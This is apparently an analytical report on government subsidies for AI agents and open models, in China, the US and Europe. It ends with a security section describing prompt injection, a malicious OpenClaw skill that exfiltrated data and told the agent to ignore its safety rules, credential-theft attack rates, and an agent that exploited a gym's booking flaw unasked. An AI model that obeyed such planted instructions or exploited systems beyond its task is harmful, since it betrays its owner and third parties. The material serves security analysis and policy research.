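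The help with installation is easier to defend. Nikkei reported that nearly all Chinese users had trouble with registration, payment and setting up the gateway, so free installation removed an obstacle. At the commercial price of 500 yuan per installation, Wuxi's limit of 1 million yuan for each cloud platform would cover 2,000 of them. But the subsidy would also put OpenClaw on the computers of people who could not have set it up themselves and would probably struggle to secure it.

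### Warnings from the central government

According to Gordon, Bloomberg reported on 11 March, four days after Longgang's draft, that the authorities had warned government agencies and state-owned enterprises against installing OpenClaw on work devices. China's largest banks are state-owned enterprises. The same day, the National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with a central ministry, published guidance on reducing OpenClaw's security risks. The main concerns were the program's access to personal data and the damage a badly configured agent could do.

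These warnings did not ban private firms from using OpenClaw, so a factory in Longgang could still claim its 40% subsidy. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* concluded that the central authorities had no unified policy and were tacitly allowing local experiments. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in Jiemian News that tools such as OpenClaw made it easier to start a business, but that the platforms offering them should carry out security assessments.

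It is unclear whether the warning covered a modified version of OpenClaw on a government server. Longgang had included public services among the fields for its demonstration awards. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes a local version, DinTal Claw, already in use in Futian, another Shenzhen district. It reviewed seven types of document for health permit changes within minutes, which had taken staff up to a working day. Xiao Yanghua, chief scientist at the company that developed it, said that it ran inside the government's external network and used existing cloud security.

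Another part of the state, the National Supercomputing Internet Platform, gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens to use within two weeks, then charged 0.1 yuan per million. The earlier ten-call example used 95,000 tokens, so the free tokens would cover about 105 such requests, and each further request would cost about 0.01 yuan.

### The cloud companies' rush

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all offered OpenClaw or something derived from it within a few weeks. ByteDance's cloud business sold ArkClaw, which runs OpenClaw on rented servers and connects it to messaging apps. Alibaba's cloud business released a version for phones, and Tencent opened its own skill community, SkillHub. Smaller developers also released products, such as Moonshot's Kimi Claw and MiniMax's MaxClaw.

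Free installation brings these companies paying customers, and Longgang gave Moonshot a particularly good opportunity to attract them on 14 March, when they jointly held an "OpenClaw conference". Moonshot's engineers installed OpenClaw for visitors and handed out trial access to Kimi Claw. By promoting a free program, the district also promoted a particular company's paid service, which is not improper but is a concrete example of the incidence question.

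A good part of the grant money could also go to closed commercial products, even though the programme is named after an open-source project. The heading of Longgang's voucher measure refers to "OpenClaw-type" tools, which could include agents whose code is private. Another measure would cover 30% of AI content companies' bills for leading Chinese models, up to 1 million yuan a year, whether or not the developers publish the weights.

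Nikkei noted that the Chinese versions used Chinese language models and processed data on domestic servers or the user's own machine, which should address many of the central government's concerns about data leaving the country. Neither measure stops prompt injection or makes a malicious skill safe.

### After March

Longgang's draft set a three-year term but left the start date blank. Longgang does not appear to have published a final version, and neither it nor the other places in the table seem to have released a list of recipients, the total paid or the number of firms that moved there because of the measures. Some of the grants may have been paid without publicity.

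A few parts of the Longgang package did appear. In June the district advertised a free seven-day course for 40 would-be founders of one-person companies. Those who later started a business there could get two months of free housing, the same period as in the March draft. According to 罗 (2026), in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名*, the students would build their agents on Coze, ByteDance's agent platform.

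By September the district was promoting its own agent, 龙爱企, which tells firms about government policies and business opportunities. 颜 (2026), in *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系*, reported that firms could receive free tokens for three months, up to 1 billion each from a total of 100 billion. If every firm took the maximum, the tokens would cover 100 firms, and the district has 13,000 AI and robotics companies. An official valued 1 billion tokens at about 10,000 yuan. At that rate, all 100 billion would be worth about 1 million yuan, half of what Longgang had offered a single firm in March, but they would be worth only 10,000 yuan at the supercomputing platform's promotional price.

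According to the same report, Longgang had paid more than 10 million yuan under a separate robot voucher scheme. The district evidently publicises large payments, so the lack of a figure for OpenClaw may mean that it paid little or nothing. That is weak evidence, because a new scheme can take months to make its first payment.

*龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景* (颜, 2026) describes the targets Longgang set in October for a new provincial AI and robotics zone. By 2028 the district aims to have more than 90% adoption of agents and other new smart products, 1,000 showcase applications and one national-level open-source AI community. Neither this report nor the September one mentions OpenClaw.

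Other governments continued to subsidise agents, usually as support for one-person companies. On 18 June, seven central ministries and agencies called for faster development of such companies. Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, formally issued its measures six days later. The district covers up to half of a company's computing costs, with a limit of 200,000 yuan a year. There are three payment levels, based on how many tokens or model calls the company uses (羊城晚报's *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施* (2026)). A company just below a threshold therefore has a reason to run its agents more than it needs to.

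Beijing's city government adopted a more sensible policy in July. 虎嗅网's *北京发布全国首个省级智能体专项政策，十条措施推动智能体技术落地与交付* (2026) reported that the city would encourage companies to charge for the value of an agent's work instead of the tokens it consumed. But the same policy allowed districts to try token vouchers. One of them, Dongcheng, proposed paying half of companies' computing or model costs, up to 1 million yuan, and allowed seven days for comments, compared with a month in Longgang (新京报's *北京多区竞发“英雄帖” AI“一人公司”迎来黄金时代* (2026)).

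The wider policy has outlasted the enthusiasm for OpenClaw, which had cooled by the end of August. It is unknown how many subsidised agents are still running, but DeepSeek is a discouraging precedent for the districts. The official who spoke to Nikkei said her government had pushed staff to use DeepSeek's model in 2025, but a year later they mostly used ByteDance's Doubao.

### Why a count of new firms would not be enough

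If Longgang announced that its one-person companies had increased from 1,000 to 1,600 in the year after the draft, Tencent's free installations, falling model prices and Guangdong province's 16 March plan, *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026), could each explain part of the rise. A district could also add hundreds of one-person companies by changing its definition. Gordon described one as a firm with a single shareholder, while Haizhu accepts businesses with up to ten people.

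Comparing Longgang with neighbouring Longhua would not solve the problem. Longhua published its own draft three days later, so the comparison would at best measure the difference between the effects of two subsidies. It would also double-count firms that moved between the districts. If both started with 1,000 companies and 50 moved from Longhua to Longgang, Longgang would have 100 more companies than Longhua, even though nobody had founded a new one.

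Districts that offered no grants would make a better comparison if they had been growing at the same rate before March as the districts that did. Even then, a district with many software firms may have been more likely both to offer grants and to benefit from the OpenClaw craze without them.

Longgang could use its own records to check the narrower question of whether firms adjusted their spending, or at least the costs they reported, to fit the grant. The subsidy on extra spending stops at 5 million yuan, so an unusual number of applications for projects costing about that much would suggest that they did. To find out whether use lasted, the district could ask recipients for their hosting and model bills six months after the last payment.

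## Programme records: why the United States, Europe and other governments pay for open AI

The Chinese districts mostly offered to pay firms for using an existing agent program. The best-documented programmes elsewhere pay for making models or maintaining code. Officials and advocates give these main reasons for this spending: helping scientists, keeping up with China, relying less on foreign suppliers, gaining influence abroad and maintaining shared code.

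### Science: the OMAI project

In August 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) announced that it would receive $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from NVIDIA for AI models. The five-year project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Multimodal models work with images or video as well as text. NSF's share comes from its programme for research infrastructure that costs too much for an ordinary grant but less than a large national facility.

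According to NSF, powerful models now cost more to build than university laboratories can afford, which limits what academics can study. Ai2 must therefore build a set of fully open models, trained on scientific data and papers, for researchers to use in analysing studies, writing code and drawing charts. The first applications include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. The money also supports teams at four universities, in Washington, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico.

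Noah Smith, who leads OMAI, explained on NVIDIA's blog that researchers who have the training data can trace a model's response back to similar examples. If a model correctly predicts the melting point of a new compound, for instance, a chemist can check whether the answer was already in a paper the model had seen. Telling researchers to use a commercial open-weight model would have cost NSF much less, but few developers make this kind of check possible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the details of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

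Ai2's *NSF OMAI*, the project's web page, lists releases including the Olmo 3 language models in November 2025, the video model Molmo 2 in December, a coding agent in January 2026 and a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo Hybrid, in March. It is unclear how many of these the grant made possible, because Ai2 was already publishing OLMo and Molmo models before the award. The list also includes a training method dated July 2025, a month before the announcement. The project's computing cluster came online only on 7 May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), so Ai2 presumably trained all the listed models on other machines.

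The cluster should make it clearer what the grant adds. At the end of November Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies saved throughout their training. A day later it released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Ai2 did not credit OMAI in either announcement. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but Ai2 made Olmicro small so that researchers could compare how abilities develop at different sizes. Ai2 also reported that outside researchers had used its earlier models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, which is better evidence of scientific value than a list of releases.

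Ai2 has lost senior staff despite its funding. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that Microsoft's recruits included Ranjay Krishna, who had led the development of Molmo. The interim chief executive, Peter Clark, responded that Ai2 remained committed to OMAI and had a broad, experienced team. Publishing everything limits the damage somewhat, because another laboratory could continue from the data and code, but it would be harder to replace the people who know why earlier attempts failed.

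### NVIDIA's share of the cost

Ai2 planned to spend the new funding mainly on computing, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*, and NVIDIA's contribution includes its own hardware. NVIDIA therefore sells the main complement to the models it is helping to pay for. It gains when researchers write software for its chips and when others buy chips to run the resulting models. In July 2026 it also signed an open letter defending open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

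NSF's announcement does not divide NVIDIA's $77 million contribution between cash and equipment. The split affects how much the contribution cost NVIDIA. If it were all equipment valued at the selling price, and the equipment cost a third of that price to make, NVIDIA would have spent about $26 million. But that would be the full cost only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When customers are waiting for every chip, each one given away costs NVIDIA its full selling price in lost revenue.

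The arrangement still looks good for taxpayers, since $75 million of public money helped fund a project twice that size. It works like the matching grants in the economic theory and has the same weakness, which is that NVIDIA might have been willing to pay more.

### How far $152 million goes

A US company, Arcee AI, built an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters for about $20 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. At that price, OMAI's whole budget would pay for seven such models, and NSF's share alone would pay for three. But models become outdated quickly, and the budget has to last five years, at about $30 million a year. Building one such model each year would use two thirds of that, leaving a third for Ai2's other research under the programme.

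Competing with the very best open models would cost more. There is no good public figure for the leading Chinese models. A widely quoted estimate of $5 million for DeepSeek's V3 is misleading about what it takes to develop one, as Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* points out. Its own estimate is that a developer needs at least 10,000 of the most advanced chips. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, running them for a year would cost

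10,000 × 8,760 × $2 = $175 million

which is more than OMAI will receive in five years. OMAI's annual budget would rent about 1,700 such chips, if Ai2 spent nothing on staff.

OMAI's budget suits a research programme, since scientists do not need the world's best model to study how models learn. But it is far too small for the other aim in NSF's announcement, which was to make sure the United States produces "the leading open models".

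### Rivalry with China: the AI Action Plan and ATOM

That second aim came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argues that open models help start-ups avoid dependence on one supplier, let organisations keep sensitive data to themselves and allow rigorous academic research. It also argues on geopolitical grounds that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American and reflect American values.

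The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models. It recommends making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It sets no budget for building an open model.

The main existing US programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners give researchers computing time, data and software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. NSF has since added State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs to widen access to computing. Much of the research NAIRR supports has little to do with open models. One team, for example, trained a model to identify farm pests, and another tested whether AI could untie knots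 in a simulation. NAIRR spreads its resources among many small projects, which is sensible for science but will not produce a model to rival DeepSeek's.

The ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, called for that kind of concentrated spending in August 2025. It is a campaign and has no grants to give. Nathan Lambert, who later co-wrote *The ATOM Report* on model downloads, launched it in the newsletter Interconnects as "a community movement" and ruled out fundraising or starting an organisation. Supporters sign a statement calling on companies, charities and government agencies to pay for at least one laboratory with 10,000 advanced chips, and preferably several, but it does not specify how much each should pay. Some reports describe ATOM as a government programme, possibly because Lambert worked at the time for Ai2, which announced the NSF-funded OMAI award ten days after ATOM's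 text came out.

ATOM argued that AI researchers build on the best open models, and that these increasingly come from China. Much of the research on training models by trial and error, for instance, used Alibaba's Qwen. ATOM counted at least five Chinese laboratories releasing models that matched or beat the best American open model, while the United States relied mainly on Meta. It also raised concerns about hidden backdoors and censored answers, and compared cheap Chinese models to the subsidised exports that have undercut American manufacturers.

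Americans can already download the Chinese models for free, and a public good is equally useful wherever it was made, so paying $175 million a year for a second one looks wasteful. The same objection applies to the comparison with subsidised exports, because Americans who use the models benefit from whatever Chinese companies or taxpayers spent.

ATOM partly answers this by pointing out that researchers who use Qwen depend on Alibaba to publish the next version and cannot examine its training data for signs of tampering. These are reasons to maintain one good, fully open American model as a fallback, but it wouldn't need to lead in downloads, which are a poor measure of use anyway. A fallback could be a generation behind the leading models and would cost much less.

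In September 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* backed a statement from the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, calling for more investment in American open models. It stressed competition, local control and lower costs, reasons that would apply in any country.

### The Energy Department's new open model

The US Department of Energy (2026) launched its Genesis Open Models Initiative on 7 August. The first model, Genesis-Science-1, is meant to do scientific computing work, such as modernising old simulation code or planning the next run of an experiment. Arcee is building it with scientists from the national laboratories.

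The department has not published a budget for the model, and much of its support may not be money. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company will secure the computing power and train the model, while the laboratories supply data, design realistic tasks and check the results. The department also invited universities and companies to contribute, offering them early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report (Department of Energy, 2026). The first applicants had a week to apply and, if selected, two more weeks to deliver, which favoured groups whose data was already in good order.

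Genesis-Science-1 will probably be less open than OMAI's models. Arcee promised to publish the weights, a technical report and some demonstration material, but did not list the training data. One likely reason is that contributors can set terms for how others handle their material. Without the training data, a chemist using Genesis-Science-1 might be unable to check whether the answer to a question was already in it.

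Open weights would still let a laboratory keep the same version for years, as Arcee emphasised, which would help a scientist reproduce a result in 2031. Reflection AI, another American open-weight developer, made a similar case when it agreed in May to supply models to the national laboratories, telling Axios that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model" (*Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is an exaggeration, since scientists already use closed models, but their work is harder to reproduce when the supplier can withdraw the version they used.

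Arcee also gains from the partnership. It receives expert help that a company would struggle to buy, and it sells access to its models. By mid-September investors valued it at more than $1 billion, but the partnership's contribution to that figure is unknown because they may have been impressed mainly by Arcee's earlier models.

Both agreements belong to the Genesis Mission, a much larger programme to speed up science with AI. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Only part of this money concerns open models, and the size of that part is unknown. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October companies including NVIDIA, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the mission's consortium $2.4 billion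 in AI tools and computing credits. As with subsidised hosting, a laboratory that builds its tools around a free closed model may stay with it when the credits run out, and developers of open models would then have to persuade the laboratory to switch back.

### Independence: Europe and Switzerland

European governments worry about depending on American companies as well as Chinese ones. The European Union's main attempt to build a fully open language model is OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025 and covers the EU's official languages and several others. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres share the work, led by Charles University in Prague. Europe's public supercomputers provide the main computing power outside this budget, so the full public cost is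 higher.

The consortium's early output was mostly datasets and small reference models for comparing them. Its budget is roughly double what Arcee spent on its large model, but its twenty organisations have to coordinate and also pay for research on many languages. ATOM warned that dividing an investment into small projects would not produce leading models, and the warning applies here. In the consortium's defence, a company working alone would have little reason to collect good text in Maltese or Latvian, and no single laboratory has native speakers of every language.

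Switzerland took a more concentrated approach. Its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on text in more than a thousand languages and published it under a licence that allows commercial use. According to Mozilla's report, they released the weights, the data and the training code. The cost is hard to compare with Arcee's $20 million because the training ran on a public supercomputer and no customer paid a market price for it.

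The main criticism of such models comes from the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), which advises governments against building national models from scratch, arguing that they soon become obsolete and that most of the value lies in adapting and using models. Apertus was well behind the best open models when it was released. Ukraine is taking the cheaper approach the institute prefers by adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national model. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote in the report's foreword that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

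Ukraine's approach is probably better value for a government that needs a working service soon. Ukraine can keep using its current version of Gemma even if Google stops releasing new ones. But it cannot inspect Gemma's training data, and it would have few people who knew how to train a replacement. A national project such as Switzerland's Apertus trains those people, and their skills outlast the model. The case for Apertus is therefore stronger if Switzerland treats it as an education and research programme than if officials expect it to replace commercial models.

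Neither approach removes the dependence on hardware suppliers. The Swiss trained Apertus on NVIDIA chips, and the Tony Blair Institute stresses that open models leave countries reliant on a few companies for chips and cloud services. A country that owned all of its model's code could still be unable to run it if an American supplier refused to sell to it.

### Influence abroad and the advice to middle powers

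The same institute also argues that open models can bring political influence, and that the United States and China both export them to draw other countries towards their technology. The influence can come through the equipment that goes with a model. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. It can also come through the applications built on a model, when a country's firms have adapted so much software to one family of models that switching would be expensive.

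The institute's advice is meant for "middle powers", countries that have strong technology industries but cannot compete in building the most advanced models. It recommends that they publish valuable datasets, help maintain common tools and use government purchasing to favour open standards. It also recommends that they agree on shared tests for AI in fields such as health. One small country could hardly persuade a large American company to change anything, but a developer would have good reason to pass a test that ten governments accepted.

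Ukraine is again the example. It has published the code of Diia, a government app with more than 23 million users, so that other countries can copy it. Its minister presents this as leadership. The institute gives no budget for the influence it expects, and no measure of what Ukraine has gained from other countries copying its code.

There is good reason to doubt that giving away a model brings influence, because neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government could switch off a copy that a Kenyan hospital had downloaded to its own server. The institute would presumably reply that most users rent computing power and come to depend on the services around a model. That is plausible, but the influence would then come from the cloud contract, and a government could subsidise the cloud service directly. For middle powers, the shared tests and joint purchasing look more promising than the free code,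 because foreign companies cannot simply take them and leave.

The institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded the cloud company Oracle. Advice to spend less on training national models and more on using AI would tend to help cloud companies, although the institute also tells governments to avoid being tied to one supplier.

### Upkeep: Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

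In December 2021 engineers around the world rushed to repair Log4j, a small free program that records what other software is doing, because a flaw in it let attackers take control of computers in government offices, banks and factories. A handful of volunteers maintained the program. The Tony Blair Institute uses this case to argue that governments should pay to maintain shared code as they would other critical infrastructure.

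Germany already pays for the maintenance of open-source software. Its economics ministry set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, which became the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. It pays developers under contract to fix security problems, improve testing and clear old faults in code that many other programs rely on, and the result must remain open source. By late 2024 it had invested about €24 million in some 60 projects, including Log4j. That is an average of €400,000 per project, and OMAI's budget would pay for several hundred projects of that size.

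Of these programmes, this one most closely matches the free-riding problem in the economic theory. Critics can fairly ask why German taxpayers should pay for repairs that help everyone. As in the ten-firm example, the answer depends on how much Germany itself benefits. A €400,000 repair that saves German organisations €1 million is worth paying for, even if foreign organisations save ten times as much. If German organisations save less than the repair costs, Germany should look for partners to share the bill.

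The agency's results are hard to measure because nobody sees the attacks that a successful repair prevents. It can count the faults its contractors fix, but unless someone grades them by severity, a spelling mistake counts as much as a serious security hole. Much of the work it funds on neglected programs would probably not happen otherwise, though this is probably less true of famous programs with corporate sponsors. The agency mostly pays for ordinary software rather than models, but AI agents also benefit because they run on a great deal of such software.

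### What official records reveal about motive

Announcements show the reasons officials want to give in public, and NSF's announcement of OMAI gives several. Brian Stone, then running the foundation, spoke of scientific breakthroughs and American leadership, while Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, spoke of models that would "set the global standard". Nobody ranked these aims, so officials could later judge the project by whichever one it had met.

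The terms of a grant are often better evidence of a government's motive. Ai2 has to publish its data and methods, which Chinese laboratories can use as freely as American ones. That suits a scientific aim well. It would be an odd way to keep a technical advantage over China, but it could help make American models the standard, since a standard needs users everywhere. The terms therefore make some versions of the rivalry motive less likely without ruling it out. If the Energy Department released only the weights, a wish for tools that its laboratories control would explain that better than a wish for science that outsiders can check.

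NSF did not say which other proposals it turned down or what Ai2 would have built without the money. Its announcement also includes no target for how capable the models should be or how many researchers should use them, so it is unclear what would count as failure.

The records also rarely show what an agency gave up to fund a programme. In November 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, the department gave up whatever experiments those funds would have supported. The $5 billion total doesn't separate new money from money that agencies would have spent on research anyway, so it can't show whether funds were diverted.

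## Security tests and incidents: what happens when insecure agent software spreads

Grants like those of the Chinese districts put agents on more computers, which gives attackers more potential targets. Security researchers have examined OpenClaw closely since January 2026 and have gathered a good deal of evidence on how it fails.

### Why an agent is riskier than ordinary software

An agent may carry out dangerous instructions in a letter that a word processor would only display. Krebs on Security (2026) described agents as blurring the line between data and code. An ordinary program takes its instructions from its code and treats a letter or web page as data. An agent puts its instructions and the text it reads into the same prompt, as with the plumber's email in the earlier example, and the model has to work out which sentences are orders from its user.

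Randolph Barr, head of security at Cequence, told Assured Intelligence (2026) that OpenClaw combines three things that security staff usually keep apart. It reads text from outsiders, can access private files and accounts, and acts by itself at high speed. Removing any one of the three limits the damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails but cannot send anything cannot forward the mailbox to them.

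An agent with less access will also be less useful. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems both more interesting and more dangerous. Programmers can repair particular faults, but they can't easily remove a risk that comes from the agent's ability to act on its own, because that ability is the reason people install it.

An agent can also cause trouble without an attacker. TechSpot reported that an Australian man asked OpenClaw to book a morning gym class in the summer of 2026. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and, without being asked, used it to jump the queue. This harmed the gym and its other customers, not the agent's owner, so he had little reason to prevent it.

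### A popular skill that stole data

Skills are the easiest way for an outsider to put instructions into an agent. In early 2026 Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" on OpenClaw. Their scanner reported nine problems, including two critical and five high-severity ones. The skill made the agent send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without telling the user. It also contained instructions to ignore the agent's safety rules and not ask for permission.

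Someone had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the registry, so a cautious user who chose skills by popularity would have picked it.

Cisco tested only one skill, so the result doesn't show how common malicious skills are. The company also sells security products and used the test to announce its scanner. Still, the test showed that OpenClaw would run a plainly malicious skill at the time, and others can repeat the test because the scanner is open source.

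Chang and colleagues also cited research that found at least one vulnerability, a mistake that an attacker might exploit, in 26% of 31,000 skills. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* gives a higher figure for popular ones. These percentages include skills whose authors meant no harm but made mistakes such as storing a password carelessly, so they are much higher than the share of skills that steal.

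### How many skills are malicious

The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the end of January and found 341 malicious ones, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). Koi named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc and later raised its count to 824. By 5 February, another company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The malicious skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that people use to pay for language models.

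Larger surveys found much lower rates. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes one that collected 98,380 skills from public registries and confirmed 157 as malicious by watching how they behaved. In *MalSkills* (2026), researchers ran a new detector on 150,108 skills from seven registries. The detector flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 of those by hand.

| Survey | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
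|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit, in *ClawHub Security Signals* | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| The survey described in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |

The first rate is more than forty times the other two, mostly, it seems, because Koi examined one small registry during an attack. The 703 malicious skills that researchers gathered from ClawHub for *MalSkillBench* (2026) also came mainly from a few large campaigns. The malicious share of listings can therefore rise or fall sharply when one attacker arrives or a registry deletes one account. The low figures are probably undercounts. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious ClawHub skills, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their detectors had flagged.

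A user's risk depends on how many people install a skill, which these shares don't account for. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) partly addresses this through its sample. The study scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August, excluding skills that nobody installs and the most popular ones, which already get plenty of scrutiny.

Publishing on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The registry did not check who its publishers were, so an attacker who lost one account could open another for free. ClawHub now scans skills, as some other registries do, but *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

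Scanning can also fail because a skill can change after it passes. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal passwords. A check on the day of publication would have missed that code. The article also reported that one family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, though some may have come before the change, and a download does not mean a theft.

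Scanners also flag harmless skills. More than a third of the skills that *MalSkills* flagged were not confirmed as malicious. OpenClaw reported on its blog that ClawHub moderators closed more than 700 cases in one month, and about 460 of these were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious. A stricter scanner would catch more malicious skills but also create more appeals for moderators to review.

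### Installations open to the internet

People who run OpenClaw control it through a web page that, by default, only opens on the computer running it. Some make the page reachable from the internet so they can use it from elsewhere. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 such installations on 31 January 2026. The project's instructions recommended a safer way to connect from outside.

Within weeks, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations at 28,663 internet addresses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, 63% of the observed installations were vulnerable. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that an attacker could have taken complete control of the computer in 12,812 cases, nearly a third of the total. Many of these owners were running old versions, so a published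 fix would not have protected them until they installed it.

SecurityScorecard also matched 549 of the installations, about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity. This does not show that OpenClaw caused the breaches, because somebody careless enough to expose an agent may well have had other weak software on the same machine.

In later counts, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 in February and Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. According to longform.social, both figures are sound and differ because the companies measured at different times and in different ways. It also noted that closing one network port removes a machine from the headline count even if the machine has other problems.

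Nobody has a reliable total for installations, so the share that owners have exposed is unknown. The Censys count would be 6.3% of the total if there were 1 million installations in March, and 1.3% if there were 5 million.

### Agents under controlled attack

Researchers can try actual attacks on an agent they own, whereas internet scans only find machines that look vulnerable. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested QClaw, an agent derived from OpenClaw, with 205 attacks of thirteen kinds, and 113 (55.1%) succeeded.

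The success rate varied greatly by type of attack. Attempts to obtain passwords and similar credentials worked 85.7% of the time, and attempts to send data out worked 80%. Attempts to hide what the attacker had done worked in only 35.7% of 28 cases. The overall rate of 55% therefore depends on how many attacks of each type the researchers included, and it doesn't measure the chance that a typical user suffers an attack. Still, it is alarming that the agent gave up passwords so readily.

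In an earlier study that drew more attention, *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had switched off the guardrails, given the agents broad powers and used no sandbox, then presented the results as OpenClaw's default behaviour. Steinberger also argued that each agent is meant for one trusted person, so anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its powers.

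The objection is only partly right. *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, states that the sandbox is off by default and that the agent runs commands on the owner's computer without asking first. An agent run with the default settings therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the agents in the study. Many of the Chinese grants were also for businesses, where several people are likely to share an agent and customers are likely to send it messages.

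*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, found that most studies examine one type of attack or one part of the program. An agent that resists hidden text in web pages may still save a bad instruction in its memory and follow it a week later, which a study of web pages alone wouldn't detect.

### Repairs and what version 2.0 left open

Researchers have also found many faults in OpenClaw's own code. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports. It published 535 of them as genuine, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, with only 14 of 109 proving genuine. Steinberger said the repaired faults included authentication flaws, ways to escape the sandbox, and mistakes in how the program asked for approval.

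The project decides which reports are invalid, so an outside check is useful. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited OpenClaw in 2026 under a programme run by OpenAI, which is also one of the foundation's donors. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities: two high severity, sixteen medium, six low and none critical. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), OpenClaw fixed all those it could act on in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. In one recurring problem, an agent that was already running could keep using access after its owner had withdrawn it.

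OpenClaw calls version 2026.8.1 its 2.0 release, and TechSpot credited it with big security improvements. When the agent needs a password, the user can now type it into a masked box, so it never enters the conversation or reaches the model. The program shows where a plugin came from before installing it, and a one-time approval expires if an automated task changes its behaviour.

TechSpot also noted that the sandbox was still off by default, which is probably the most important gap. Without the sandbox, a malicious skill can do roughly what the owner can do. The sandbox's standard setup runs the agent's commands without a network connection, on a system they can't alter, so a malicious skill inside it would struggle to send anything out.

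OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* warns that the program also keeps passwords and keys unencrypted in a database file protected only by file permissions. Anyone who copies the file from a stolen laptop or a backup may be able to read them. Encryption would give less protection against a malicious program already running on the machine, because OpenClaw has to unlock the secrets to use them. The documentation recommends an outside password manager for people who need better protection. It also describes a feature that lets an agent use a password on approved websites without seeing it, but that feature is off by default too.

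An expert can change these settings in an afternoon, but the people who queued for free installation in Shenzhen were presumably less able to. Most of them probably kept the settings the installer left.

### Paying for installations or for maintenance

The effect of a subsidy on losses depends on which of these it pays for. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a country has 10,000 installations. Their owners have exposed 5% of them to the internet, each exposed installation has a 10% chance of a loss during the year, and the average loss is 20,000 yuan. The expected loss is

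installations × share exposed × chance of loss × size of loss

= 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 20,000 = 1,000,000 yuan

The government now pays for 5,000 more installations. The new users know less about computers, so they expose 10% of theirs. That adds 500 exposed machines, as many as the first 10,000 installations produced, and the expected loss doubles.

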